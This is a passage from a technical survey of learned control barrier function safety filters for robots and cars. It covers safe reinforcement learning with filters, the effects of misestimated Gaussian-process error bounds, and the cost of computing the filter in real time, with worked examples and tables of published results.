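In *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Robust Control Barrier Functions* (2021), Emam, Notomista and colleagues replace the network fitted to past corrections with the filter's own equations. They object that the network is only an approximation and that the learning algorithm still treats the filter as part of an unknown environment. The filter's output can change abruptly near an obstacle, and the algorithm treats this as a sharp change in the dynamics.

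Their learning algorithm, soft actor-critic (SAC), trains a critic network to estimate the future reward of an action. They train the critic on the executed action instead of the proposed one. To update the policy, they use the QP's optimality conditions to calculate how a small change in the proposed action would change the filter's output, and from that how it would change the estimated reward.

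For a QP with one active constraint and no slack, the derivative of the filtered input with respect to the proposal is

I − (L_g h)ᵀ(L_g h)/‖L_g h‖².

This matrix removes the part of a change in the proposed action that points across the constraint and keeps the part that runs along it. A robot moving in a plane can therefore learn which way to go around an obstacle. With one input, there is no direction along the constraint, so the derivative is zero. In the car example, the filter still outputs −1.11 m/s² when the proposal changes from 1 to 0.9 m/s². The slack in Emam and colleagues' QP makes the derivative slightly different from zero, but for machines with one input, the benefit probably comes mainly from the better-trained critic.

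A GP learns the residual, which again depends only on the state. The filter stays in place at deployment and solves one QP per step. The supporting theorem guarantees forward invariance if the true residual lies in the learned set and the barrier is valid, but it does not cover steps that need slack. Emam and colleagues also use barriers of higher relative degree for cars and a quadcopter, but present those results without proof.

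Emam and colleagues ran each training method ten times and observed no safety violations. Their comparison is more informative than the RL-CBF paper's because every method has a filter. In a robot task with round obstacles, differentiating through the filter helped only slightly. In a five-car chain, it clearly reduced the number of episodes needed. The version that ignored the filter in its updates failed to learn a meaningful policy in several runs. The unknown disturbance in the chain affected only the other cars, so the controlled car's input gain was again correct.

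When training accounts for the filter, the critic learns low values around the training obstacles, and the policy keeps avoiding those places after the obstacles have moved. Emam and colleagues therefore tested a modified critic that uses the executed action for the current step but estimates later rewards as if the filter were absent. With a filter for the new obstacles in place, the robot trained with the modified critic reached its goal in 63 percent of 200 new layouts, compared with 17 percent for the ordinary method. For the quadcopter, the figures were 69 and 52 percent.

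### Training with a filter and deploying without one

In *CBF-RL*, Yang, Werner and colleagues (2025) use the filter only during training. They want the policy to learn the safety condition itself, because a humanoid robot has little spare computing time and noisy state estimates.

Their method does not learn a dynamics model. The filter uses a simplified one, in which the robot's velocity is the input, and random variations in the simulator prepare the policy for errors. The algorithm executes the filtered action but adds a penalty based on the original proposal:

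min(h' + αh, 0) + exp(−‖proposal − filtered action‖²/s²) − 1.

Here h' is the rate of change that the proposal would cause, α plays the role of γ in the barrier condition, and s is a constant. The first term becomes more negative as the violation that the filter prevented gets larger. For the car with α = 1, it is −3.8 for a proposed acceleration of 1 m/s² and −12.8 for 6 m/s², although the filter replaces both with the same braking command. The rest of the penalty is zero when the filter leaves the proposal unchanged and approaches −1 for large corrections.

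They tested the two parts separately on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal among obstacles. The table gives success rates over 1,000 random environments:

| Used in training | Filter at deployment | No filter at deployment |
|---|---|---|
| Filter and penalty | 99.0% | 92.7% |
| Filter only | 98.8% | 38.7% |
| Penalty only | not tested | 91.9% |
| Neither | not tested | 51.4% |

The policy trained with only the filter did not experience the consequences of bad actions. Without the filter, it did worse than a policy trained with no safety measures, which had experienced collisions. With the filter on, it performed almost as well as the policy trained with both safety measures.

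When the policy ran without a filter, most of its safe behaviour came from the penalty. Adding the filter in training raised success from 91.9 to 92.7 percent, which could be due to chance with 1,000 environments. With random disturbances in the dynamics, success rose from 87.6 to 91.7 percent, which is stronger evidence of a benefit.

Both versions that used the filter learned faster than the others and avoided violations during training, which would matter most if training took place on a real machine. This fits the earlier results, but learning faster does not mean that the policy has learned to be safe. An engineer who plans to remove the filter has to penalize its corrections during training and should test the policy without it.

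Yang and colleagues prove a result about the filtered training runs, not about the policy they deploy. For the simplified model with time steps of length Δt, they show that after k steps

h ≥ (1 − αΔt)^k h(0) − μ/(αΔt),

where μ bounds the error from treating h as linear over one step. The last term vanishes as Δt goes to zero. The result assumes that the filtered robot stays in some bounded region. No theorem covers the policy without its filter, so its safety rests on measured success rates and robot trials.

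### Planning with a learned barrier

A predictive controller avoids the problem of corrected actions because it applies the safety condition while planning. Kaypak, Krishnamurthy and Khorrami (2026) present one such controller, PECTS, in *A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. At each step, PECTS samples many sequences of future inputs, predicts their outcomes and replaces the parts that fail the barrier condition. It then executes the first input of the sequence with the highest predicted reward. PECTS has no separate policy to train, and it keeps the safety condition at deployment.

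PECTS learns the dynamics, the reward and the barrier itself. An ensemble of neural networks predicts the mean m and covariance Σ of the next state. A sensor labels nearby states as safe or unsafe, and another network learns h from these labels. This network has a fixed limit L on its slope, which allows a simple sufficient condition:

h(m) − L√(tr Σ) ≥ κh(current state).

The trace tr Σ is the sum of the variances of the state components. Under the model, the left side is a lower bound on the expected value of h at the next state. The simulations use κ = 0.95, which corresponds to η = 0.05.

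Σ describes random noise in the motion. More data can improve the estimate of that noise, but the margin does not go to zero as it does when a GP's standard deviation vanishes. To allow for gaps in the data, PECTS assigns each simulated trajectory a randomly chosen network at every step and accepts an input sequence only if all its trajectories pass, although the networks can still share an error.

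Kaypak and colleagues prove that the true system meets the expected barrier condition if the chosen action satisfies the learned condition with a margin of at least L(ε_μ + ε_q), where ε_μ bounds the error in the predicted mean and ε_q bounds how far the model underestimates the spread. Training encourages a spare margin, but the guarantee depends on error bounds that PECTS does not supply and that they do not establish in their simulations.

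If PECTS finds no acceptable sequence after five attempts, it drops the constraint and looks for inputs that maximize the barrier margin, ignoring the reward. This happened early in training and became rare later.

They tested PECTS on three simulated vehicles, each with two tasks. For each combination, they trained five controllers and ran each for 200 episodes. PECTS had no violations. A similar predictive controller, which penalized states that a classifier marked as unsafe, also had no violations in five of the six combinations, but was safe in only 89.5 percent of episodes in the sixth. This controller earned more reward than PECTS on all three path-following tasks, so PECTS gave up some performance for its safety. The three methods without a predictive model each had violations in at least five of the six combinations, even though they trained for 5,000 episodes instead of 500.

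These figures are for controllers after training. Kaypak and colleagues do not report how many collisions occurred during the 500 training episodes, when PECTS was still learning both the dynamics and the barrier. On a real robot, those collisions would matter as much as the final result.

They also bound the probability that the vehicle leaves the safe set within a given number of steps. In one episode with a simulated car, an existing bound stayed close to 1 throughout. Their new bound, which uses the noise distribution, was close to zero for leaving within the next 25 steps, or half a second. For the next 40 and 50 steps, it rose whenever the car came near a wall. The bound multiplies the current value of h by 0.95 for every step ahead, so over a full episode of 1,000 steps h shrinks to almost nothing and the bound is practically 1. Even the half-second result relies on the true noise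 distribution, which a robot outside a simulator would have to estimate.

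## What happens when the uncertainty is misestimated

The tightened condition guarantees safety only while the true residual stays within its error bound. If the residual exceeds the bound slightly, the machine may leave the safe set, but often only by a short, predictable distance.

### From a missed bound to a shorter gap

In this section, let e stand for the excess error: the most by which the true h' can fall below the value that the filter guarantees. Then

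h' ≥ −γh − e.

If e is constant, h + e/γ has the same derivative as h, so

(h + e/γ)' ≥ −γ(h + e/γ).

This is the ordinary barrier condition for h + e/γ. A machine that starts in the safe set therefore stays where h ≥ −e/γ.

In the car example, if the residual exceeds its bound by 0.5 m/s², then e = 1.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. With γ = 1, the gap may end up 0.9 metres shorter than the rule requires, as on the unmodelled slope earlier.

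*Input-to-State Safety With Control Barrier Functions* (Kolathaya and Ames, 2018) studies this kind of loss for disturbances added to the input, as d is added to the car's acceleration. It defines a set as input-to-state safe if a larger set around it is forward invariant and the enlargement depends on the size of the disturbance. *Safe Controller Synthesis with Tunable Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2021) adds that the larger set must equal the original when the disturbance is zero. The set h ≥ −e/γ meets both requirements. *Safety-Critical Whole-Body Control for Humanoid Robots via Input-to-State Safe Control Barrier Functions* (2026) applies the idea to humanoids.

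Whether the loss is acceptable depends on what lies outside the safe set. The car's rule leaves a gap of 25 metres at 14 m/s, so losing 0.9 metres is harmless. If h is a robot's distance from a wall, any negative value means a collision.

### When the loss is not gradual

The argument needs a constant limit on e. Kolathaya and Ames give an example without one:

x' = −x + x²u, with the safe set x ≤ 2.

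The system x' = −x + x²u is safe with u = 0. But if a constant disturbance of 1 enters through the input, the system becomes x' = x² − x. A state that starts at 2 then grows to infinity in about 0.7 seconds, because the disturbance's effect on h' is multiplied by x², which grows with x. Kolathaya and Ames solve this by adding L_g h, here −x², to the input. Together, the disturbance and the added term can then lower h' by at most a quarter of the squared disturbance, so x stays below 2.25.

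Alan, Taylor and colleagues (2022) applied input-to-state safety to a full-size truck in *Control Barrier Functions and Input-to-State Safety with Application to Automated Vehicles*. When the filter had no robust term, the truck violated the safe distance because of errors in its response to commands. After they measured these errors and redesigned the filter to allow for them, the truck kept a safe distance.

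The excess error can also grow because the machine reaches its limits. Suppose the car is on the boundary at 24 m/s and the filter commands −5.56 m/s², but the road is wet and the tyres can deliver only −3 m/s². At first h falls at 4.6 m/s, and it keeps falling for about 1.5 seconds, until the car has slowed to 19.4 m/s. By then the gap is 3.5 metres too short. A larger γ would not help, because the filter already commands more braking than the tyres can provide.

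In *Koopman Control Barrier Filters in Reinforcement Learning*, Kushwaha and Biron (2026) made a simulated quadrotor 5 percent heavier. Its thrust could vary by only 10 percent around the level needed to hover, so the extra weight used up half of the upward reserve. In the three-dimensional tasks, the quadrotor broke its altitude limit in every episode despite the safety filter. It also did so when the filter used the simulator's nominal physics instead of the learned model, even though the nominal physics had a one-step error 10 to 1,000 times smaller on the quadrotor at its normal weight.

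The failures were attributed to the added weight and the thrust limit, not the learned model. However, neither model included the added weight, so the test does not show how a filter that learned the new weight would perform. Some of the failures were also avoidable, since policies trained with a penalty for violations and no filter broke the limit in 65 and 73 percent of episodes.

### A length scale that is too long

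A GP kernel's length scale sets how far a measurement influences the predictions around it. With the kernel's length scale of 2 m/s, the car's one reading of d = 0.5 at 20 m/s gives a two-standard-deviation interval of −1.29 to 1.89 at 22 m/s. With a length scale of 10 m/s, the same reading would give an interval of 0.04 to 0.93.

Suppose the car shifts up a gear at 21 m/s and loses some engine braking, which raises d to 1.2. The first interval contains the new value, but the second misses it by 0.27 m/s², and the gap may end up half a metre too short.

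A length scale that is too short is much less dangerous than one that is too long. *Practical and Rigorous Uncertainty Bounds for Gaussian Process Regression* (Fiedler, Scherer and Trimpe, 2021) proves that a uniform bound still holds in this case, because the function space of the kernel with the shorter length scale contains that of the kernel with the longer one. The paper states that the bound needs no change, but a given function can have a larger norm under the kernel with the shorter length scale. For example, residuals of 0.5 at both 20 and 21 m/s require a norm of at least 0.52 with a length scale of 2 and 0.66 with a length scale of 0.5. An engineer who shortens the length scale should therefore also raise the norm bound.

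To test both mistakes, Fiedler and colleagues generated 50 random functions and drew 10,000 noisy data sets of 50 points from each. When the true length scale was 0.5 and the GP used 0.2, the bound never failed. When the true length scale was 0.2 and the GP used 0.5, some functions broke the bound more often than the chosen failure probability δ allows:

| δ | Functions out of 50 that broke the bound too often |
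|---|---|
| 0.1 | 2 |
| 0.01 | 6 |
| 0.001 | 12 |
| 0.0001 | 13 |

The stricter settings failed more often because the multiplier rose only from 3.88 to 4.64 while the permitted failure rate fell by a factor of 1,000. A wrong kernel therefore harms the strongest guarantees most. The failures also depended on how the test functions were generated. Tests using another common method found no failures, so a simulation can easily miss the problem.

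### A guessed norm bound

*On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* (2024) measures what a wrong multiplier or norm bound does to SafeOpt, one of the safe tuning algorithms mentioned earlier. The test used one function from a family with an RKHS norm of 10, and 10,000 runs for each choice:

| Error bound | Runs with a safety violation |
|---|---|
| Constant multiplier of 2 | 2,862 |
| Rigorous multiplier, norm guessed as 2.5 | 1,338 |
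| Rigorous multiplier, true norm | 0 |

The target failure probability in the second and third rows was at most 1 percent. With the wrong norm, the actual failure rate was 13 percent, although the formula was correct.

In a further experiment with 100 functions and the constant multiplier, the interval missed part of the function in 27 percent of data sets on average, though the rate varied greatly between functions. All the measurements came from a quarter of the region on which the test checked the interval. Far from the data, the interval extends about two prior standard deviations on each side of zero, but a function with a norm of 10 can take values far outside it. The same problem arises for a barrier filter that has rarely operated near the boundary of its safe set.

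### Hyperparameters fitted to the same data

Engineers usually choose the length scale by maximizing the marginal likelihood, the probability that the GP assigns to the measurements. With few measurements, both long and short length scales may fit the data well. This method keeps only the one with the highest marginal likelihood and calculates σ as if that length scale were certain.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche (2021), in *Gaussian Process Uniform Error Bounds with Unknown Hyperparameters for Safety-Critical Applications*, instead find a range that contains the true length scales with a chosen probability. They calculate σ with the shortest ones in the range. On several data sets, they counted how often test points fell outside the interval:

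| Data set and number of training points | Fitted hyperparameters | Average over many hyperparameters | Range of hyperparameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Boston house prices, 50 | 41% | 36% | 19% |
| Boston house prices, 450 | 48% | 44% | 35% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 850 | 98% | 76% | 8% |
| Sarcos robot arm, 10,000 | 97% | not tested | 1% |

The 97 percent figure does not by itself show that the fitted length scales were wrong. The test used an interval of √2 standard deviations on each side, and even with a correct GP, the true value would fall outside it 16 percent of the time at any one point. According to the printed formula, the test also compares the interval with noisy outputs, although σ covers only the noise-free function. With thousands of training points, σ can be far smaller than the noise, and then even an accurate GP's intervals would miss most test points. The comparison still favours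 the range of hyperparameters.

Capone, Lederer and Hirche provide more direct evidence from a simulated robot arm. They gave a tracking controller only 10 training points and set its gains from the error bound. The tracking error stayed within the required limit when the bound used the range of hyperparameters, but not when it used either of the other two methods.

Barrier filters often use fitted hyperparameters too. Leung and Paré fitted theirs to only 20 noisy observations in each of the repeated simulations described earlier. The observed violation rate differed more from the permitted failure probability when that probability was small, which is when a user would most want to rely on the guarantee.

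### Biased, late and outdated measurements

A GP assumes that measurement errors average out. In their work on bandit exploration, Capone and colleagues also assume that errors in the derivative measurements are independent. A biased or delayed sensor breaks these assumptions.

More data can make the filter less safe when the measurements are biased, because the GP's interval shrinks around the wrong value. Suppose the car measures its acceleration with an accelerometer on a 5 percent downhill slope. An accelerometer does not sense the pull of gravity, so it misses the 0.5 m/s² that the slope adds, and the measured residual d is 0. After one reading, the upper end of the interval is 0.20 m/s², 0.30 below the true residual. After 100 readings at the same speed, the upper end falls to 0.02, and the possible shortfall in the gap grows from 0.54 to 0.86 metres.

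Measurement delay can cause an even larger error. If a car has been braking at 6 m/s² and releases the brakes, a lagging speed measurement makes it appear to keep slowing at 6 m/s² with a command of zero. The GP then learns d = −6, and the filter permits far too much acceleration. Pan and colleagues avoid differentiating noisy measurements by fitting the predicted trajectory to the recorded states, but this does not correct for a sensor that reports the states late.

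The model can also lag behind a changing environment. Pan and colleagues' filter solves its QP 100 times per second and updates its error bound 10 times per second, but retrains its model only twice per second. If a hill steepens so that d grows by 1 m/s² every second, a model half a second old is wrong by 0.5 m/s². Pan and colleagues report that training delays caused safety violations in an earlier adaptive filter.

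### A margin calibrated on the wrong policy

In Kushwaha and Biron's main experiment, the policy changes after the margin is set. They use a Koopman model, which adds nonlinear functions of the state to the list of variables so that a linear equation can approximate the dynamics. They run a data-collection policy, fit the model, and choose a margin that covers 95 percent of the errors on held-out data.

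On fresh data from the data-collection policy, the margin covered 94 to 96 percent of the errors. On policies trained by reinforcement learning, coverage fell as low as 3 percent for the quadrotors and 0.2 percent for HalfCheetah, a simulated running robot. Coverage was lower for policies whose actions differed more from those of the data-collection policy.

A trained controller collected the data, with very little random noise in its actions. Only about 3 percent of the variation in the motor commands was independent of the state, so the regression could not separate the motors' effects from the controller's usual reactions. The estimated effects of the four motors on vertical speed were wrong by +37, +352, +92 and −238 percent, so the model had the wrong sign for the fourth motor's effect.

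These errors fell to between −25 and +12 percent when the random noise during data collection was much stronger. After a full revision of the models, median coverage on the quadrotors rose to between 88 and 96 percent. It reached only 53 percent for the simulated robot HalfCheetah and 64 percent for Walker, another simulated robot, probably because the model did not capture contact with the ground.

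This margin was the same at every state, whereas a GP that learns the effect of each control input might have given high uncertainty for the motors. But a GP that takes only the state as input, like the one in RL-CBF, could make the same error as the Koopman model.

Average coverage is still a poor measure of safety, because an error matters only when the filter is close to its limit. On the quadrotors, at most 3 percent of steps were close to the limit, and the barrier condition failed on at most 0.1 percent of steps. On HalfCheetah, 99 percent of steps were close to the limit. Coverage on those steps was 95 percent, about the same as on the quadrotors, but the condition failed on 4.8 percent of all steps.

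### Too much uncertainty

*PACSBO* (2024) notes that a high norm bound can make a learning algorithm overly conservative, while a low one can make it unsafe. An engineer who distrusts the model may enlarge the margin, but in a barrier filter too large a margin can also be unsafe, because there may be no command that meets the tightened condition.

Kushwaha and Biron found that too large a margin can make safety conditions impossible to meet together. They used CartPole, where a cart must balance a pole while both stay within limits, and tested trained policies with a range of margins, starting with eight times the calibrated one. All 10 policies from one learning algorithm failed at that first margin because the conditions on the cart and the pole conflicted. When they tested the margins in a different order on fresh episodes, all 10 passed.

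Recalculating the margin on a new policy's errors restored coverage for the badly identified quadrotor models, but the margins grew by a factor of 5 to 13. In one case, the margin became larger than the change in the barrier that the motors could produce in a single step.

The result depends on what the filter does when its solver fails. Full braking is usually a reasonable fallback for a car, although a vehicle behind may hit it. A filter that relaxes the safety condition returns the command that violates it least, but it calculates the violation with the same doubtful model. If the software instead passes the policy's command through, the machine has no protection in the states where the model is most uncertain.

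### Remedies and what they still assume

Each of these remedies replaces one assumption with another:

| Remedy | Cost | Remaining assumption |
|---|---|---|
| A range of hyperparameters | Wider intervals and about twice the computation of a standard GP | The residual is a draw from a GP with hyperparameters in the range |
| An inflated bound | More conservatism and a higher risk of infeasibility | The engineer has chosen a large enough number |
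| A limit on the residual's slope | Intervals that widen steadily away from the data | The limits on the slope and the noise are correct |
| A margin that adapts to recent errors | Errors occur before the margin grows | A long-run average is good enough |
| Tests of the finished filter | Hundreds of trial runs | The filter and its environment stay the same |

Using a range of hyperparameters has another drawback if an engineer applies the full theorem, because the theorem's multiplier contains the term 2‖y‖/σₙ, where ‖y‖ is the length of the measurement vector. For 100 readings of 0.5 with a noise level of 0.1, this term is 100. Capone, Lederer and Hirche suggest a smaller multiplier if the predicted mean barely changes across the range, and used a small constant in their experiments. This practical method accounts for uncertainty in the length scale but loses the formal guarantee.

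The inflated bound of Fiedler and colleagues keeps its guarantee if the engineer can put an upper limit on the difference between the chosen kernel and the true one. In their test with the wrong length scale, it contained every function. However, its average width was about 95, whereas the known norm of 2 already confines the functions to between −2 and 2, a width of 4, without any data.

Limiting how fast the unknown function can change with its input avoids the need for a kernel. *On Safety in Safe Bayesian Optimization* proposes this for tuning controllers, and the same idea can bound the car's residual d. If d changes by at most 0.1 m/s² for each 1 m/s of speed and sensor errors are at most 0.1 m/s², a reading of 0.5 m/s² at 20 m/s means that d is between 0.2 and 0.8 m/s² at 22 m/s. The paper argues that engineers can derive such slope limits from physics or detailed simulations. *Safe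 exploration in reproducing kernel Hilbert spaces* objects that a slope limit is about as difficult to estimate as an RKHS norm. The slope limit has a clearer physical meaning, but it would miss the sudden change of gear in the earlier example.

Online calibration does not need such a limit in advance. Kushwaha and Biron reduce the margin slightly after each error it covers and increase it by 19 times as much after each miss. During training, this made a large difference for Walker and HalfCheetah, the two robots whose models remained poor. With the adaptive margin, the trained policies broke their speed limit on 2.4 percent of steps for Walker and 0.0 percent for HalfCheetah, compared with 31.9 and 72.3 percent with a fixed margin.

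The guarantee behind such methods is weak over short runs. In *Safe Control using Learned Safety Filters and Adaptive Conformal Inference*, the average miss rate after T steps differs from the chosen rate α by at most

(max(α₁, 1 − α₁) + λ)/(λT),

where α₁ is the starting value of the target miss rate, which the filter adjusts after each step, and λ is the learning rate. With α and α₁ both 0.05 and λ = 0.01, this is 9.6 percentage points after 1,000 steps, so the miss rate could still be 14.6 percent. The method also does not certify that its learned backup policy is safe.

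A simpler monitor compares each new measurement with the GP's prediction. If more than about 5 percent of the errors exceed two standard deviations, including measurement noise, the model is probably overconfident. This check can reveal a poor length scale only at speeds the car has visited. It would also miss the accelerometer's bias, because the GP predicts the biased readings correctly. Comparing the accelerometer with the wheel speeds would reveal the bias.

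Kushwaha and Biron also test the finished controller. They fix the policy, choose a sequence of margins in advance, and run up to 300 fresh episodes with each. A margin passes if at most 8 of the 300 episodes are unsafe. The procedure stops at the first failure and returns the last margin that passed. With at least 95 percent confidence, any margin it returns has a true risk of at most 5 percent per episode. This guarantee holds however inaccurate the model is. Of 80 filtered policies, 68 passed, and none was unsafe in more than 5 percent of 200 further episodes.

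These tests are easy to run in simulation, but on real hardware the unsafe episodes could cause damage. The certificate also applies only if the filter stops adapting, so a filter that keeps learning would need new tests after each update.

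## Computing the filter in real time

A filter that keeps learning has to finish its calculations before the next command is due. At 1,000 commands per second, it has one millisecond to update the GP, predict the residual with its error bound, and solve the QP or SOCP. Typical control applications need between 100 and 10,000 updates per second, according to *Gaussian Process-Based Real-Time Learning for Safety Critical Applications* (Lederer, Ordóñez Conejo and colleagues, 2021).

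### What each step costs

To fit a GP to N points, a computer factorizes the N × N matrix of kernel values, which takes about N³/3 operations. It can extend the factorization to include a new point in about N² operations. The predicted mean is a weighted sum of N kernel values, so computing it takes about N operations. Computing the variance requires solving a system of equations with the factorized matrix, which takes about N² operations at every new state.

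| Operation | Order | 100 points | 1,000 points | 10,000 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Factorizing the matrix | N³/3 | 3 × 10⁵ | 3 × 10⁸ | 3 × 10¹¹ |
| Adding a point | N² | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |
| Querying the mean | N | 10² | 10³ | 10⁴ |
| Querying the variance | N² | 10⁴ | 10⁶ | 10⁸ |

On a processor that performs 10 billion operations per second, factoring the kernel matrix for 1,000 data points takes about 30 milliseconds, and a variance query takes 0.1 milliseconds. With 10,000 points, the factorization takes about 30 seconds and the query takes 10 milliseconds, ten times the 1 millisecond available to a filter running at 1,000 Hz. A sensor that supplies one reading per millisecond produces 10,000 points in ten seconds. Changing the kernel's length scale requires a new factorization for each value tried, so a fast filter rarely has time to refit it.

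The computation needed to solve the optimization depends on the number of inputs and constraints, not on the amount of data. A QP with one constraint has the closed-form solution given earlier. An SOCP needs a numerical solver, but Choi, Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *Constraint-Guided Online Data Selection for Scalable Data-Driven Safety Filters*, consider this step easy because the problem is convex. They identify computing the variance as the bottleneck. A computer can factorize the matrix before the machine starts, but computing the variance still takes on the order of N² operations at every control step.

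### Keeping the number of points fixed

Gutierrez and Hoagg limit the cost by keeping exactly p points, split between a local group, for accuracy near the current state, and a global group, for accuracy elsewhere. All p points start as copies of the first reading. Each new reading then replaces an old one as follows:

1. The algorithm finds the local point with the least influence on the prediction at the current state, meaning the one whose weight in the predicted mean is closest to zero.
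2. It moves this point to the global group.
3. For each global point, it adds up the kernel values between that point and the whole data set. It deletes the point with the highest total, since the other points come closest to duplicating it.
4. It adds the new reading to the local group.

In the car, a long drive at 20 m/s produces many nearly identical points, so the algorithm deletes those first and keeps an isolated reading from 28 m/s. But it ignores a point's age, so if the road has changed since the 28 m/s reading, the outdated value may stay in the model indefinitely.

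The algorithm also avoids inverting the kernel matrix from scratch. To delete a point, it removes the corresponding row and column from the stored inverse and subtracts a correction from the rest. Let A be the result, and c the column of kernel values between the new point x and the remaining points. With ζ = Ac and τ = k(x, x) − cᵀζ + ρ², the inverse that includes the new point consists of four blocks:

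- A + ζζᵀ/τ for the remaining points
- −ζ/τ for the new column
- −ζᵀ/τ for the new row
- 1/τ for the new diagonal entry

These steps need only matrix-vector products and the outer product of a vector with itself, so the number of operations falls from order p³ to order p². With 1,000 points, this reduces an update from about 0.1 seconds to well under a millisecond on the processor assumed above. With 100 points, even a full inversion would take only about 0.1 milliseconds, so at that size keeping the number of points fixed matters more for speed than the recursion does. Rounding errors can build up over millions of updates, so the software should occasionally recompute the inverse in full.

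Their filter also has a closed-form solution. It includes a slack variable multiplied by the value of the barrier, so the slack can let the barrier fall faster inside the safe set but has no effect at the boundary, where the barrier is zero.

### The pendulum and the ground robot

The pendulum and wheeled-robot simulations each used 100 points, 50 of them local, and updated the GP and the command 1,000 times per second of simulated time. Gutierrez and Hoagg report neither computing times nor the processor used, so the simulations do not show that a computer could make these updates in real time, although the operation counts suggest that it could.

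The pendulum's unknown dynamics consist of spring-like forces and friction. With a prior standard deviation of 10 rad/s² and a norm bound of 100, the initial error bound is

10 × √(100² + 100) ≈ 1,005 rad/s².

The constants of the simulation give the true residual. At the 45-degree limit, with the pendulum momentarily at rest, its size is

(0.5 × 0.785 + 0.35 × 0.785³)/0.01125 ≈ 50 rad/s².

The initial bound is therefore about 20 times the residual. Almost all of it comes from the assumed norm bound, since the 100 points in the multiplier add only 5 rad/s². Counteracting an error of 1,005 rad/s² would take a motor torque of 11.3 N·m, about 32 times the 0.35 N·m limit that the simulation places on the proposed torque. The simulation doesn't limit the filter's output torque, but with a real motor limited to 0.35 N·m, the filter would be infeasible near the edge of the safe set until it had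 learned more. If all 100 points were at one state, the bound there would fall to about 10 rad/s².

The robot weighs 10 kg and drives on a 30-degree slope among four round obstacles, inside walls and with limits on its speed and turning rate. To keep the closed-form solution, Gutierrez and Hoagg combine these seven requirements into one barrier with a smooth approximation of the minimum. The approximation is never higher than the true minimum and at most 0.1 lower, which makes the safe set slightly smaller. The initial bound for the forward acceleration is again 1,005, now in m/s², but the true residual is only about 5 m/s², mostly from the slope.

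The earlier comparison of fixed and updated error bounds corresponds to the first and last rows below. The middle row changes the controller that proposes the commands, which also uses an estimate of the residual:

| Filter | Controller | Pendulum | Robot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Learned | Learned | Follows its reference | Reaches its targets |
| Learned | Initial | Does not follow its reference | Misses its targets |
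| Initial | Learned | Leaves its reference near the limits | Misses its targets |

In the second case, the pendulum's filter did not have to change the controller's input, so the poor tracking came from the controller's model. Improving the filter alone is therefore not enough for good performance. The GP already computes the mean for the filter, so passing it to the controller adds almost no computation.

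### Many small models

Cheng and colleagues limit the data more simply, by keeping only the latest batch. But after a long cruise, the latest 1,000 readings may include no braking, and the filter may then be unable to certify a braking command.

Lederer, Ordóñez Conejo and colleagues instead keep all the data but divide them among many small GPs. Their method, LoG-GP, starts with one GP. When that GP has 100 points, the algorithm splits them between two new GPs, usually at the mean of the input that varies most, and it repeats this whenever a GP is full. The splits form a tree, and the algorithm sends each new reading down the branches to one of the small GPs at the ends. Where neighbouring GPs overlap, the prediction is a weighted average of their means. If the tree stays reasonably balanced, the time needed for an update grows only with the logarithm of N, and the time for a prediction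 with the square of that logarithm.

They measured average times on the Sarcos robot-arm data, with 44,484 samples and 21 inputs:

| Method | Prediction | Update |
|---|---|---|
| LoG-GP | 0.12 ms | 0.16–0.17 ms |
| 200 random features | 0.17 ms | 1.6 ms |
| Earlier local GPs | 0.94 ms | 1.1 ms |
| 100 inducing points | 19 ms | 16 ms |

LoG-GP was about as fast on a data set of two million measurements. *Networked Online Learning for Control of Safety-Critical Resource-Constrained Systems* (2022) cites update rates of up to 1 kHz for the method. These times are averages, but a control loop must also limit how long its slowest step takes.

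LoG-GP keeps a valid error bound because the error of a weighted average is at most the weighted average of the errors. With M small GPs, each gets a failure probability of δ/M, which raises the multiplier slightly. The margin is also wider because each GP has only part of the data. In a simulated tracking task with measurements taken only when the model was too uncertain, LoG-GP needed 1,741 measurements, while an exact GP needed 1,310. But after about 120 seconds, the exact GP's calculations took longer than the time between measurements.

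Random-feature and inducing-point methods approximate the GP itself, so error bounds for exact GPs do not automatically apply to them. Random features replace the kernel with a sum of simple functions. Any error in this approximation can grow by a factor of about (N + 1)²/σₙ² in the predicted mean, where N is the number of data points and σₙ is the noise level. With N = 1,000 and σₙ = 0.1, that factor is about 10⁸, so an accurate bound would need more features than is practical on most machines.

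Inducing points are a small set of points that stand in for the full data. Zhang, Wen and colleagues (2024), in *Real-Time Adaptive Safety-Critical Control with Gaussian Processes in High-Order Uncertain Models*, update a single inducing point from new samples and use the model in a high-order barrier filter. The approximation makes the model fast, but such a filter needs a separate proof that the approximate variance does not understate the error.

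### Choosing data for the safety constraint

Most of the data may be irrelevant to the next command, so Choi and colleagues select a small subset at each control step. They look for points that reduce the uncertainty in the input direction that raises h fastest according to the current estimate, so that the SOCP passes a feasibility test like the one described earlier. For the car, these are readings that show how the brakes affect it near its current speed.

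Finding the best subset would take longer than using all the data, so the filter uses an approximate selection that takes time linear in N. With 10,000 stored points and 100 selected, it needs on the order of 10⁴ operations to score the points and 3 × 10⁵ to factorize the small matrix, instead of 10⁸ for each full variance query. If the SOCP still has no solution, the filter solves a backup program for the input within the machine's limits that violates the condition least, but this input has no safety guarantee.

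Leaving out data does not by itself invalidate an error bound, because a GP fitted to a subset is still an exact GP, with a larger σ. The deterministic bound of Gutierrez and Hoagg therefore holds whichever points their algorithm keeps, if the bound's assumptions are true. A probabilistic bound needs more care because each new subset produces a new model whose bound may fail.

The same problem arises when a filter adds data. Lederer, Begzadić and colleagues prove safety between two model updates with probability 1 − δ, so the union bound guarantees only 1 − Nδ over N updates. In their cruise-control simulation, δ was 0.01 and the filter collected 116 points, so the bound gives no guarantee for the whole run. A 95 percent guarantee would require a δ of about 0.0004. A filter that updates 1,000 times per second would need a δ below one in a million to guarantee 95 percent for a single minute.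 The multiplier grows slowly as δ falls, so such a small δ may be practical, but the engineer has to account for the number of updates when choosing it.

### Training more slowly than controlling

A neural network's prediction time does not depend on how much data it has learned from. Training is the slow part, and Pan and colleagues run it separately from the control loop. Their filter acts at 100 Hz, recalculates its error bound at 10 Hz and retrains its model at 2 Hz. In their simulations, the model is a weighted sum of three networks, each with two hidden layers of 16 neurons. Each round of training replaces the oldest network with one trained on the latest 10 seconds of data.

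The comparison method, an adaptive barrier filter with a parametric model, processes its stored history at every control step. To run at 100 Hz, it could use only half a second of data. Extending the history to 10 seconds slowed the loop and did little to improve the model, because the model's form was too simple for the disturbance.

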